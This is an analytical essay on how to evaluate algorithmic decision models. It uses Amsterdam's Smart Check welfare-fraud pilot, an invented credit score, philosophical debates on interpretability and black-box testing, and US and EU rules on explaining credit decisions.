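Caseworkers were already choosing applications for investigation. Investigators could demand bank records or visit people at home without warning, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of their investigations. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a problem in a larger share of the cases.

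Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, with a curve for each of its 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postal codes, which could have served as a proxy for ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

They also had to decide what counted as fair treatment. The table gives four measures for the first version of the model, taken from the technical analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

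| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears to have been unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and to Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it wrote down that reason. An outsider can disagree with the choice, but could not have discovered it from the model's 15 curves.

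In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be flagged wrongly. The developers responded by changing how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to cases with a real problem if the person had a Western nationality, and to cases without one if the person had a non-Western nationality, and gave less weight to the rest. In a new test the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. But the model had already been more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly, and that gap grew.

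The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. After the council's first meetings with the developers, the city reduced the number of features and dropped age. In March 2022 the council still objected to the whole project, writing that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and should stop. It considered scoring every applicant disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

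The city piloted the model in 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications. Investigations went up instead of down, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports could explain only some of this. More than half of the past cases used in training had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A model trained on such records will tend to flag too many people, and the city could have corrected for that by raising the model's threshold for flagging an application. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain.

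In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that continuing with an algorithm that showed so much bias would have been very difficult to justify. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about another year to improve the model, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

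Caseworkers took over again. According to the city's own analysis, they were also biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model was biased against in the pilot.

### Whether developers will tell the truth

One worry about records is that their writers have an interest in looking good. Amsterdam is an example of this too. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* is the city's entry for Smart Check in a national list of government algorithms. When the city last changed the entry, in September 2025, it marked the model as out of use but kept the claims that the model treats almost all groups more equally than caseworkers do and selects applications better. The entry gives no results from the pilot. A city web page, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" but omits the council's request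 to stop.

Anyone who relied on these two pages would misunderstand what happened. However, the city had also written down its aims before the pilot. Because it had promised fewer investigations, it could not easily present an increase as a success. Records are more trustworthy when people write them before the results come in, and when people with opposing interests can check them. In Selbst and Barocas's courtroom, the applicants' lawyers can do this checking by demanding documents and questioning the developers under oath.

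In Amsterdam, journalists checked the model. Privacy law prevented the city from giving them data on individual applicants, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals. The journalists therefore had to place some trust in the city. The process also showed that the city's records were incomplete, because officials could not recreate their original division of the data into training and test cases. Some of their new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's own report on bias, though not enough to change the conclusions.

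Demanding more records may make people less candid. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that some employees resist record-keeping that others impose on them. An engineer who expects a hostile lawyer to read every note has a reason to keep doubts out of writing. Selbst and Barocas suggest that once the usual choices in building models are well known, the law might offer a safe harbor to companies that follow good practice. That protection could make it less risky for engineers to record a doubt, as long as the company also had to act on it.

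### Whether developers know their own reasons

Developers may also be unable to say why they did something. They accept a program's default settings, copy a choice from an earlier project, or let software try thousands of settings and keep the best. Kroll notes that popular ways of developing software reward quick releases and discourage careful thought about consequences. If someone asks for a reason a year later, a developer may invent one, as people do to explain strange correlations.

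Selbst and Barocas's engineer could give useful testimony without knowing why social-media data predicted default, because the engineer knew which versions the team had tested and how they compared. A developer can record a comparison without being able to explain the result. A record that nobody considered an alternative is also useful. If the lender's notes show that the team kept the browser as an input only because it was already in the database, an evaluator knows that nobody has tested the score without it and can ask for that test.

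*Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) compares building a model to the work of an agency that writes rules and has to explain them. It concludes that explaining a model's design can serve many of the same purposes as an agency's explanation of its rules. But even when developers record every choice, if nobody can follow the model itself, it is harder to tell how it will treat an unusual case or a new situation. It is also harder for data scientists to work with experts on the subject, such as the doctors who would question the asthma rule.

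### Whether careful work leads to a good model

Amsterdam's developers were more careful than most, but their model, Smart Check, still failed. Hilde Weerts, quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, said that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. If she is right, no record of Smart Check's development could have shown that it would treat applicants fairly.

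Loi and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that if a model has a justifiable goal, achieves it to a justifiable degree and is used consistently, then all its decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. They borrow this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair procedure can make its outcome fair. Their argument would explain why a lender need not apologize for every borrower it misjudges. But it applies only to a model that achieves its goal, and Smart Check did not achieve its own.

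Medicine separates the two judgments more clearly. As Kroll notes, the law holds doctors to a standard of care even though they cannot foresee every outcome. A patient's records may show that the doctor met that standard and so does not deserve blame if the patient dies. To find out whether the treatment works, researchers must look at what happened to the patients who received it. Amsterdam's records are good evidence that its officials acted responsibly, but the evidence against using the model came from those 1,600 applications.

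Developers can also work carefully on the wrong project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, told officials that Smart Check was a bad idea however well they tested it. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

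## The argument that running the model is enough

Stated reasons and development records both give an evaluator information that the finished model does not contain. Several writers think evaluators can do without most of it. Unlike a loan officer, a model answers any made-up case as often as anyone likes, so evaluators may be able to learn what they need through outside testing, which means feeding the model inputs and studying the outputs without looking at its internals or development.

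### Questions a loan officer cannot answer

Suppose a rejected applicant asks a loan officer whether an otherwise identical applicant of another race would have got the loan. Even an honest officer may not know, because the officer cannot forget the first file and judge it afresh, and may be unaware of the real reasons for the refusal.

A tester can find out how a model responds to an input by running it. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020) that algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination as people use them today, but can also help expose it, because an algorithm requires far more specificity than human decisions usually do. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein had made this argument at length in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A model normally gives the same output for the same input,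 so a tester can change one feature, hold the others fixed, and attribute any change in the output to that feature. Each test costs almost nothing, so the tester can repeat it for thousands of people.

A tester who has never seen the formula for the invented credit score, and can only enter applicants into a web page, can still measure how an installed browser affects the score. For the applicant with one missed payment and seven years at the same address, entering an installed browser raises the total from 595 to 625. The tester repeats this for the 2,000 held-out borrowers and finds a difference of exactly 30 points every time. The tester can also count the borrowers whose outcome depends on the browser, who are those with 590 to 615 points before any are added for it. If there are 240, they make up 12 percent of the held-out borrowers. Nobody could get that figure from the formula alone,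 because it depends on who applies.

The method might also have helped the pneumonia researchers, who worried about undiscovered patterns in their neural networks. They could have run the networks on each patient's record with and without asthma, then done the same for every other feature. If chronic lung disease lowered the predicted risk, the comparison would probably have shown it.

In 2018, Kleinberg and his coauthors wanted firms to store every component of a model, including the training data, so that others could examine and experiment with it. They thought access to the finished model was not enough, because discrimination can enter when people choose the training data or the target variable.

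### Reaching the same goals without interpretability

The philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be a goal at all, in an article that Pedeferri (2021) summarizes under the same title, *Against Interpretability*. People who ask for an interpretable model may want to understand its prediction, its inner workings or the justification for its prediction, and they often don't say which. An account of the inner workings may not justify the prediction. If someone asks a person why they gave a certain answer, a description of their neurons firing doesn't help. Krishnan adds that people mostly want interpretability as a means to another goal, which they may be able to reach in a different way.

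Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes three of these goals and Krishnan's answers.

| Goal | Why it seems to require interpretability | Krishnan's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Users need grounds for believing an output | Show that the model is reliable |
| Non-discrimination | People need to find a bias before they can remove it | Compare outcomes between groups, and use correction methods that work on opaque models |
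| Reconciliation | A person who disagrees with the model has to weigh two judgments | Find out which features the model considered |

The second answer is persuasive when the goal is to find a disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the racial disparity in the patient-selection model by comparing its scores with health records. But to explain the disparity or suggest a better prediction target, they also had to know that the model predicted cost.

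Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offer the fullest defense of the first answer. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue roughly as follows:

1. No human can follow the calculations of a complex model.
2. A second, simpler model that explains the first does not solve this, because people then need a reason to trust the second model's account.
3. A person is justified in believing the results of a process that is right most of the time.
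4. Evidence that a process is reliable can come from outside the process.

According to computational reliabilism, if a hospital uses an opaque program to calculate chemotherapy doses, its staff can be justified in believing that a dose is right because the program is reliable. The evidence for reliability comes from four sources. Developers compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result depends on some simplification in the model, look at how earlier systems succeeded or failed, and draw on expert judgment.

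This is a stricter standard than good test accuracy. Buijsman notes that a model that predicted criminality from faces could do well on a technical test and still count as unreliable, because experts reject the connection. Reliability also varies by location. Durán and Jongsma point out that IBM's cancer-treatment system, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

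The argument relies on expert judgment, so it depends on interpretability more than it seems to. An expert can object to a model's use of faces or asthma only after learning that the model uses them. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they would add transparency to the list of evidence for reliability.

They also limit their conclusion to belief. A reliable program may correctly warn that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Doctors who all trust the warning and put safety first may still act differently. Some would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) were among the critics who addressed this gap between justified belief and justified action. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, they found some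 of the argument compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

### An accurate model and the people who use it

Even if only accurate results mattered, an accurate model would not guarantee them, because a person usually makes the final decision. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and others in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants without help were right 55.5 percent of the time, while those who also saw the answers of a system with 86 percent accuracy were right 53.9 percent of the time. When these participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases.

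People can also rely on a model too much. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 job candidates with a model's help. Recruiters with an 85 percent accurate model did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. If a lender replaced its score with a better one, its loan officers could stop reading the files and miss mistakes they used to catch.

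Explanations might not solve the problem. Buijsman reports that lists of important features, the kind of information Krishnan suggested for reconciling human and machine judgments, have produced little or no improvement in experiments. In a few studies, explanations designed to make a particular answer easier to check reduced overreliance. Buijsman accepts that if people get better results with an opaque model than with an explainable one, there is no objection based on results. That is a reason to test the decisions people make with a model as well as the model itself.

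Also, Buijsman thinks, like Vredenburgh, that applicants can't challenge a decision without knowing the reasoning behind it, and a figure for overall accuracy doesn't give them that reasoning.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Defenders of opaque models often reply that human reasoning is opaque too. Alex London, whose argument Buijsman describes, points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they worked. London concludes that where medicine lacks such knowledge, insisting on an explainable but less accurate model can harm patients, because doctors will miss diseases or order unnecessary tests.

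Zerilli builds on this by arguing that a machine doing a human official's job should, at least at first sight, meet the same standard of explanation as the official. When a city council bans tall buildings, it is enough to know that the members wanted to protect the area's parks and believed the ban would do so. This explanation leaves out nearly everything that happened in their brains, but people can use it to judge the decision.

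Zerilli argues that explanations of a model's decisions should be brief, like those officials give for their own decisions, and about as useful for predicting behavior. They do not have to describe the model's actual calculations. If an explanation reveals that a parole model connects a prisoner's Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for picketing with a high risk of crime, the prisoner can challenge the decision without knowing anything about the network's parameters.

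Zerilli does not think prediction alone is enough. Someone could simulate a decision-maker perfectly and still not understand why it decided as it did. The person judging the decision also needs to know the field, such as what counts as prudent lending. Even then, they may know a model's reasons and be "none the wiser about what to make of them", like the applicant who knows about the 30 points for a browser.

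The comparison with people is also weaker when a test is easy to run on a machine and impossible to run on a person. If a lender can check in an afternoon how its model treats 100,000 invented applicants, it is hardly unfair to require the check just because nobody can test a loan officer that way. Creel and Hellman also warned that a widely used model can shut the same people out everywhere, which one loan officer cannot do. And if officials' explanations are poor, people can demand better ones rather than lower the standard for machines.

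### Explanations that only fit the result

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, reject a central part of Zerilli's position. They argue that people who must judge a decision need the actual reasons for it, and that post-hoc explanations often do not provide those reasons.

They illustrate this with an invented law school that admits students based on their college grades and LSAT scores. Using data on 150 made-up students, they trained a linear model, which made nine mistakes, and a small neural network, which made six. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. Suppose the school uses the network but explains it with a straight line that follows the curve closely near the average student. Around an LSAT score of 165, the line and the curve give almost the same answers. But an applicant with a score of 175 would conclude from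 the line that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, when the network requires about 3.4.

The school could draw a new line for each applicant, as methods like LIME do. The explanations may then contradict each other. In Babic and Cohen's example, two students are rejected, but under the line that explains either student's rejection, the other would have been admitted. If the students compare their explanations, they will find that neither describes a rule the school applied to both.

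Babic and Cohen compare the explaining method to a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge denied parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma, and gives the lack of a diploma as the reason. The pattern is real, but the judge may never have considered diplomas. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that would have fit the decisions just as well. The prisoner might spend a year earning a diploma that doesn't help, and a lawyer might challenge a rule that the judge never used. Babic and Cohen also think such explanations cannot support blame or praise, because blaming or praising someone usually requires knowing why they acted.

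One reply comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that people want a justification for a decision more than they want its cause. On this view, a bank can give a rejected applicant any legitimate reason that is consistent with the data, even if its model relied on something else. Under the invented score, the lender could tell the applicant with 595 points that the refusal was due to the missed payment. That reason is legitimate and even useful, since the applicant would have scored 635 without the missed payment. But the applicant would never learn that the browser was worth 30 points, which is the part of the rule they would most want to contest.

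The disagreement with Zerilli depends partly on how many cases an explanation has to fit. For the applicant with a score of 175, the straight line predicts the wrong decision, so it fails by Zerilli's own standard. If a brief explanation correctly predicted a model's decisions for everyone the model might affect, Babic and Cohen's complaint about misleading advice would mostly disappear. Their complaint about sincerity would remain, because a rule can match a model's decisions without being the reason for them.

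Outside testing avoids some of these problems because it uses the real model. When the tester enters an installed browser and the total rises from 595 to 625, that result comes from the model itself rather than from a second model's estimate. Babic and Cohen say they do not oppose letting people run a model they can't understand, but they think the benefits are limited.

### Changing one feature at a time

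One limit is that features are often connected, so changing one can produce a record of a person who could not exist. Suppose the lender adds age to its score, and a tester wants to know how the model scores young people. The tester takes the record of a 60-year-old who has lived at the same address for 35 years and changes only the age, to 25. The training records contained no such person, so the output may reflect an accident of training, and it doesn't show how the model scores real young people.

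The tester can make the case possible by also reducing the years at the address to, say, three. The score then changes for two reasons. Under the original rule of 5 points per year, the shorter stay alone lowers the score by 160 points. The model may look very unfair to young people if the tester counts those points as part of the effect of being young, and neutral otherwise. The choice depends on whether it is fair to count something that young people have had no time to build up, and the tester can't determine that from the model's outputs.

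The same problem is worse for race. If a model does not take race as an input, an applicant's race has no direct effect on the result, and a tester has no race input to change. The model may still use neighborhood as a proxy for race. To find out, the tester has to compare real applicants of different races or decide which other inputs to change to represent a change in race.

### Models that agree on every test

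Tests are also limited to the cases someone tries. A second score could work exactly like the invented one up to 20 years at the same address, but subtract 10 points for each year after that. None of these applicants has an installed browser.

| Missed payments | Years at address | Invented score | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 595, refused | 595, refused |
| 1 | 12 | 620, approved | 620, approved |
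| 0 | 20 | 700, approved | 700, approved |
| 0 | 30 | 750, approved | 600, refused |

A tester faces the underspecification problem if nobody in the test set has lived at the same address for more than 20 years. The two scores then agree on every test, but using the second can mean turning away people who have stayed in one place for decades, most of whom are older.

The tester can try every possible input to a model this small. With 0 to 12 missed payments, 0 to 80 years at an address and two kinds of browser, there are 13 × 81 × 2 = 2,106 combinations. A model with 60 yes-or-no features has more than a billion billion combinations, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take over 36,000 years.

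Testers therefore use samples. If a model mistreats a share *q* of applicants and the tester draws *n* applicants at random, the chance of missing all the mistreated ones is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Running 2,000 random tests will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects 1 applicant in 100. It has an 82 percent chance of missing a fault that affects 1 in 10,000, which would harm about 10 people a year at a lender with 100,000 applicants a year. Random testing can show that a fault is rare but cannot rule out that a small group suffers from it. A tester who learns that the records included hardly anyone with more than 20 years at an address can test such applicants next.

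### What deeper access adds

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues compare what auditors can do with different kinds of access to AI systems, mainly advanced ones. Black-box access lets them only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access also lets them examine a model's parameters and internal calculations and retrain it. Outside-the-box access gives them information about the system, such as its code, documentation, training data and the developers' own test results.

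White-box access makes the search for faults more efficient. In a neural network, auditors can calculate how a small change in each input would affect the output, then use the results to search for inputs that cause faults. In the second credit score, an auditor who could read the rule for years at an address would see the reversal at 20 years without testing anyone. Outside-the-box access also helps, because information about the data and the developers' choices can suggest what to test and why a fault arose.

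Companies worry that auditors with this much access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, auditors could run their own analyses through a secure connection without being able to copy the parameters, or work in a secure room at the company.

Auditors who see only outputs also have to trust that the company gives them the same model as everyone else. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied companies that try to pass an audit by changing their answers to the auditor but not to ordinary users. They showed that a company can easily fool a regulator who relies on a public dataset. A regulator with private knowledge of the correct answers can limit how much unfairness a company hides, because answers altered to look fair may be noticeably wrong. A lender's regulator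 could, for instance, keep its own file of past borrowers whose repayment it has verified.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Even a perfect test of the lender's model would not show whether the lender could have used a fairer one. Suppose the lender approves 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants using the model's score. The tester can measure this gap and may find that the browser contributes to it. But another model might predict repayment just as well while approving 58 and 52 percent, and nobody can find that out by running the first model. Someone has to build the alternative, which usually requires training data, and compare the two.

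Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examined this search in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). One problem is deciding what counts as an alternative when the outcomes of all the available cases are already known. For example, rejected applicants who sue the lender could take its 2,000 old loans and write a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid. The rule would make no mistakes on those loans and might also narrow the gap between groups. But it would be useless for new applicants, because it only lists past borrowers who repaid. A fair comparison needs cases that neither side used to build its model.

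Laufer and colleagues conclude that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model will not work and that the definition has to include a standard of reasonableness. They also find mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search for such models, but describe them as weak. A lender has little excuse for not searching, even though it can't prove that it has found the fairest possible model.

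### Which questions outside testing can answer

The lender's score raises questions of several kinds, and the tester's web page is enough for only some of them.

| Question | Is running the model enough? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| How many points is a browser worth to this applicant? | Yes | Nothing |
| Do approval rates differ by race? | No | Real applicants whose race is known |
| Does the score predict repayment? | No | Records of who repaid, including some people the lender would normally refuse |
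| Will the browser still predict repayment once applicants know about it? | No | A trial with applicants who know the rule |
| Why does the browser predict repayment? | No | Evidence about borrowers, such as their incomes |
| Could a fairer model do as well? | No | Data to build alternatives, and new cases to compare them on |
| May a lender refuse someone over a browser? | No | A moral and legal judgment |

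For approval rates and repayment, the missing information concerns people, so testers may not need to look inside the model. Kleinberg and Krishnan's argument is well supported there. An explanation of the model would not answer the last question either, but a tester can at least find out that it needs asking. Before anyone tried changing the browser, an applicant might have assumed the lender considered only their payments and address.

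## What the law asks for

Few applicants can test a lender's score on a web page, so whether they learn about the 30 points for a browser depends mostly on what the law requires the lender to tell them. Usually the law requires only a partial description of the model. A few legal duties go further and require a lender to defend its model to a court or to bank supervisors, though American authorities weakened two of these duties in 2026.

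### The notice to a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Congress amended it in 1976 to give refused applicants a right to the reasons. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons, so a lender can't just tell applicants that they scored too low.

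Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system may list only features that the system scored. It must list every feature that was a principal reason for a refusal, even if applicants can't see what the feature has to do with credit. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example. A lender using the invented score would therefore have to disclose the browser if it was a principal reason. The lender would not have to defend using it, because the commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a feature counted against someone. For example, a lender can list "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had not lived at their address long enough.

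A notice to the applicant with 595 points might list "payment history" and "type of web browser". The applicant could check whether the missed payment was a mistake, and would learn that the browser mattered. But the lender could leave out the points, the cutoff and which browsers it prefers. The applicant would then know too little to simulate the model for that one feature, and would have no evidence about whether people who install their own browser repay more often.

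Lenders also have some freedom in deciding which reasons are principal. The commentary describes two acceptable methods and allows others. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at the cutoff or slightly above it. The features with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The table shows this for the applicant with 595 points, using invented averages.

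| Feature | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just above the cutoff | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −40 | −20 | 20 | −24 | 16 |
| Years at address | 35 | 40 | 5 | 25 | None |
| Browser | 0 | 15 | 15 | 24 | 24 |

The missed payment was the main reason this person lost the loan when compared with all applicants, but the browser was the main reason when compared with people who barely passed. Both explanations are accurate, and with so few features the lender can list both reasons. A lender with 200 features has to choose which reasons to list because, according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help anyone. The lender's choice of method may then determine whether the applicant learns about the browser.

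### Two withdrawn circulars

A lender that uses an inscrutable model may not know its own principal reasons for refusing someone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that writes Regulation B, addressed this problem in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), by the law firm Cooley, summarizes the bureau's position that using a model may violate the Act if the model is so complex that the lender cannot explain why it refused someone.

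Regulation B comes with sample forms that include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit, such as length of residence. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the bureau concluded that lenders using artificial intelligence or complex models may not rely on this checklist if the reasons on it do not accurately and specifically identify the real ones. For example, a lender that refused someone because of their web browser could not give "length of residence" as the reason just because it was the closest option on the list.

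The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars were policy statements that advised the authorities enforcing the law, so withdrawing them did not change the Act or Regulation B. Lenders still have to give specific and actual reasons. But the bureau no longer has a published view that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to do so, which gives lenders a little more room to argue that it is.

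### When a lender has to justify a disparity

American credit law also had a rule that came much closer to evaluation. Regulation B and its commentary applied the doctrine of disparate impact, also used in employment law, to lending. A lender could defend a practice that had a disparate impact by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful practice would have met that need about as well.

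Rejected applicants could start by showing a gap between the approval rates of white and Black applicants. The lender would respond with evidence that its score is valid, meaning that it predicts repayment. If the applicants then produced a model that predicted repayment equally well with a smaller gap, the lender would need a good reason for not using it. A court could consider all of this evidence without following the model's calculations.

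On April 22, 2026, the bureau published a rule, effective July 21, 2026, that removes disparate impact from Regulation B. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the bureau argues that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and that these words do not refer to the effects of an action. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never taken this position in the nearly 50 years since the Act took effect. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed in November 2025. None of the three major changes the law firm lists concerns the notices to refused applicants.

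A lender still breaks the law if it refuses people because of their race or deliberately picks a feature to keep Black applicants out. But the bureau no longer recognizes claims about unintended disparities. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, wrote in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule "guts" the bureau's fair-lending enforcement.

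Applicants may still be able to sue. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading of the Act. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. But in a lawsuit like the one Selbst and Barocas imagined, over a credit score built on social-media data, the lender could now begin by arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow the claim. If the lender won on that point, nobody would get to ask the engineer why the team used the data.

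### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of significant decisions made about them entirely by automated means. They can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about what this phrase requires. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its fullest answer on February 27, 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

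The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the case. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a customer a contract costing €10 a month because her credit standing was insufficient. It relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which specializes in them. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had violated the GDPR by not giving the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least by not adequately explaining why it couldn't. When she tried to enforce that decision, the enforcing court did not know exactly what the company had to do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

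*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the customer's credit score was in fact good, so explaining how she got it could not have explained why the operator turned her down.

The Court held that a company has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending them the algorithm is not enough. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets* (2025) quotes the judgment as ruling out the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula". A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that a detailed account of every step in the process would fail too, because it would not be concise and intelligible either.

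The Court suggested that a company might instead tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. For the applicant with 595 points, a lender could give three such answers:

- With no missed payments, the score would have been 635.
- With an installed browser, it would have been 625.
- With twelve years at the same address instead of seven, it would have been 620.

Any one of these changes would have been enough for approval. Together they are more useful than the American notice, because the applicant learns which way each feature pushes the score and roughly how much it matters. Mentioning only the missed payment would probably not meet the Court's standard, since people must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

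The Court's objection to formulas makes sense for an inscrutable model. The phone customer would learn nothing from a page of parameters, and a company could give her many such pages while claiming to be transparent. The objection is weaker for a formula as short as the invented score, which many applicants could work through themselves. An expert helping an applicant might also learn more from even a complicated formula than from a few what-if statements. The ruling does not stop a company from providing the formula as well, but the company must still give an explanation that an ordinary person can follow.

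### Whether the customer could judge the assessment

The Court wanted people to be able to challenge an automated decision as well as understand it. Some challenges need only the explanation the Court described. From that, the customer could find out that Dun & Bradstreet had used an old address or confused her with someone else. If the company's account did not match the refusal, she could point that out.

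The explanation would help her much less if the data were correct and the company had applied its rules properly. If it told her that she would have passed with a different browser, she would still not know whether browsers predict unpaid phone bills, in which population anyone had checked this, or why the company had decided to use them. The Court required the company to explain how it used her data, but not to give evidence that this use was sound. One could argue that the "principles" behind a procedure include the reasons for it, but Covington points out that the Court gave no further detail on how to describe the procedure and principles, so companies can be expected to prefer the narrower reading.

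Trade secrets are the usual reason for telling people less. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal one must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An official may therefore read a formula that the applicant never sees, but does so to decide about access, not to judge whether the formula is any good. The Court also ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. A&O Shearman expects further questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and more work for the authorities.

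### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies to decisions made entirely by automated means, so a lender may be able to avoid it by having a loan officer look at the score and make the final decision. This may not always work, because in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases because it does not require the decision to be fully automated. It applies to decisions that an organization bases on output from certain high-risk systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

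A person who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must have legal effects for that person or affect them to a similar degree. This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

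A refused borrower could learn from an Article 86 explanation whether the score settled the matter or the loan officer had other reasons, which would help the borrower decide whom to argue with. But a lender could describe the role of the score and list the missed payment, the address and the browser as the main elements without giving any reason for counting the browser. Like the GDPR right, Article 86 mainly provides a description. The Act also requires many users of credit-scoring systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them, and that assessment could contain more of what an evaluator needs.

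Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would begin to apply on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, with a delay until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk category, so a postponement could also delay the right to an explanation.

### What bank supervisors ask

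Bank supervisors can ask for much more than an applicant can. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models in 2011. The guidance, known as SR 11-7, called for a review of each model's conceptual soundness and suggested using expert judgment "to check the intuition behind the outcomes". An experienced lender checking the invented score this way would presumably have questioned the 30 points for a browser.

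On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept the review of conceptual soundness, in which reviewers should assess and document a model's design, including the key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments and selection of data. This is close to what Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to write down. A reviewer of the invented score could ask why the team recorded browsers, and might learn about the partner website.

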